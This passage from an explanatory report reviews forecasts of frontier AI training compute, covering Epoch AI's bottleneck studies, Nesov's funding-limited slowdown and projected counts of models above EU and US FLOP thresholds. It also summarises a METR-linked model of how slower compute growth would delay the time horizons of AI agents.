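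That study projected that the world's installed computing power would grow only 2.3x per year, but that training runs could grow faster because the largest used just 2.5% of the total. The 2024 study's best guess was that one run could take up to about 26% of US AI data centre capacity. If the same ceiling applied worldwide, growth of 4x to 5x per year would reach it between late 2028 and late 2029, or somewhat later if runs got longer. Growth has so far been slower than forecast, with the record rising 1.7x per year from Grok 4 to Astra. Meeting the forecast of 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 would require less growth, at 3.0x per year from Astra onward.

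Another Epoch AI study, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, estimates that three-month runs above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would be inefficient with present technology, because moving data within and between chips would take up most of the time. If the largest run grows 5x per year from Astra, it would reach this much nearer limit in August 2028. Longer runs or faster connections would raise the limit.

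In its 2025 essay on lead times, Epoch AI predicted that compute growth would slow gradually. A company can rent a few thousand GPUs almost immediately, but a large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the result. If the trend at the time continued, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until around 2035. Epoch AI acknowledged that training runs could still grow 5x per year for another year or two if companies used a larger share of their chips for training.

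So far, the opposite has happened. The essay put the growth of OpenAI's compute stock at 2.2x per year, but in November 2026 Epoch AI found that OpenAI's compute spending was growing 3x per year. Instead, the compute used for the largest known training run has grown more slowly.

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* predicts a sharper break, caused by limits on funding. He estimates that the compute of the largest training systems was on course to grow about 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55x per year, while their cost grew 2.35x per year. At that pace a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considers borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Once budgets stop growing, compute can grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, about 1.4x per year. He expects the 2028 systems to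 support training runs of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Two years of growth at 1.4x would raise that to about 10²⁹ by the end of 2030, the same figure as in *AI in 2030*. The two forecasts diverge after that, because on Nesov's path repeating the roughly 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would take until about 2050.

One commenter on the essay thought 1.4x per year was too low for the later period. The commenter argued that chip factories would keep expanding and chips would keep improving, which together might give 1.56x per year, and that chipmakers' profit margins would shrink as demand weakened. Nesov replied that lower margins would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Another commenter expected factory capacity to start limiting growth around 2028 even if investors kept paying.

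Compute has so far grown more slowly than Nesov projected. He expected OpenAI's Texas site to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, enough for a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that Astra trained there on more than 100,000 GPUs, and its estimated compute is also about a quarter of Nesov's figure. PC Gamer reports that Nvidia's chief executive has mentioned 400,000 GPUs for the next model, which would bring the hardware in line with Nesov's forecast, though later than he expected. Nesov's prediction of a break after 2028 remains untested.

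### How many models will pass legal thresholds

Compute projections matter to regulators who use training compute to decide which models to cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, which the Trump administration dropped in May 2025, used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models would exceed each threshold.

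The forecast starts with the total compute used for AI, which is projected to grow about 4.1x per year. In 2025 and 2026, 40% of this compute goes to training models that are released, and after that the share is 30%. The largest model of each year takes between 5% and 50% of the training compute. About 90% of the training compute goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest, as in past years, and most of the rest goes to models 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest. A simulation then draws models of each size until the compute is used up. The table gives the median number of models above each compute threshold by the end of the year, with 90% intervals.

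| Threshold (FLOP) | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10²⁷ | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| 10²⁸ | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 3 (0–8) |

No model with a published estimate had passed 10²⁷ FLOP by the start of December 2026. That count of zero is within the interval, but missing estimates make the counts at lower thresholds hard to check. Kumar and Manning also ran their simulation for 2020 to 2023, and its intervals contained every observed count. But they had set its parameters with data from 2017 to 2023, so this was not an independent test.

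Kumar and Manning project a median of 24 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2026, close to the 30 in Epoch AI's median scenario. For 2030, Epoch AI's three scenarios give 61, 235 and 528 models. The low scenario assumes that the hardware for the largest run never costs more than $30 billion, and the high scenario assumes that it reaches $1 trillion.

Curvature at the frontier has little effect on the number of models above a compute threshold once the frontier is far past it. In Epoch AI's sensitivity analysis, the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP depended more on how many models developers release and how compute is spread among them than on investment in the largest run. Curvature matters more for a threshold of 10²⁸ FLOP, which a model first exceeds in 2027 in the high scenario and in 2029 in the low one.

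A regulator could avoid the problem by tying the threshold to the largest model so far. The threshold would then grow only as fast as the frontier, so nobody would need to forecast the growth rate. Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest, with no upward trend from 2025 to 2028, but their 90% intervals run from 6 or 7 to as many as 35.

### How a slowdown would delay capabilities

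METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the capability of AI agents by their "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the agents complete with 50% success. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) ask what would happen to it if compute grew more slowly.

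In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which use compute E:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. After a while, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. A slowdown in compute therefore hurts twice, by limiting training runs and by limiting the experiments that make training more efficient. If training and experiments keep their shares of research compute, and both compute and the time horizon have been growing exponentially, the model implies

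growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

with c constant and both rates measured on a logarithmic scale. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Suppose research compute had been growing 5x per year and slowed to 2.5x. The time horizon would then double every 12.3 months instead of every 7, and would take 6.8 years instead of 3.9 to grow a hundredfold. A slowdown to 4.2x would add only about six months to the 3.9 years.

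Whitfill and colleagues' forecast uses OpenAI's internal projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Agents would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after growth slows.

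The historical data can't really test the relationship between compute and time horizon, because any two quantities that grow exponentially have proportional growth rates, whether or not one causes the other. Only a clear change in compute's growth rate would show whether the time horizon's growth rate changes with it. Whitfill and colleagues looked for other evidence in two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in compute but share algorithms. A single slope relating the logarithms of compute and time horizon explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and test, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model had used its compute. The slope flattened somewhat for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive.

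The forecast delays also depend on compute being the only bottleneck in research. If researchers' labour matters too, growth in the time horizon slows in full proportion to growth in compute only if labour growth also slows. The model explicitly excludes the possibility that AI systems automate enough research to speed up algorithmic progress without more chips. If that happened, capabilities could keep accelerating while training compute fell behind its trend.
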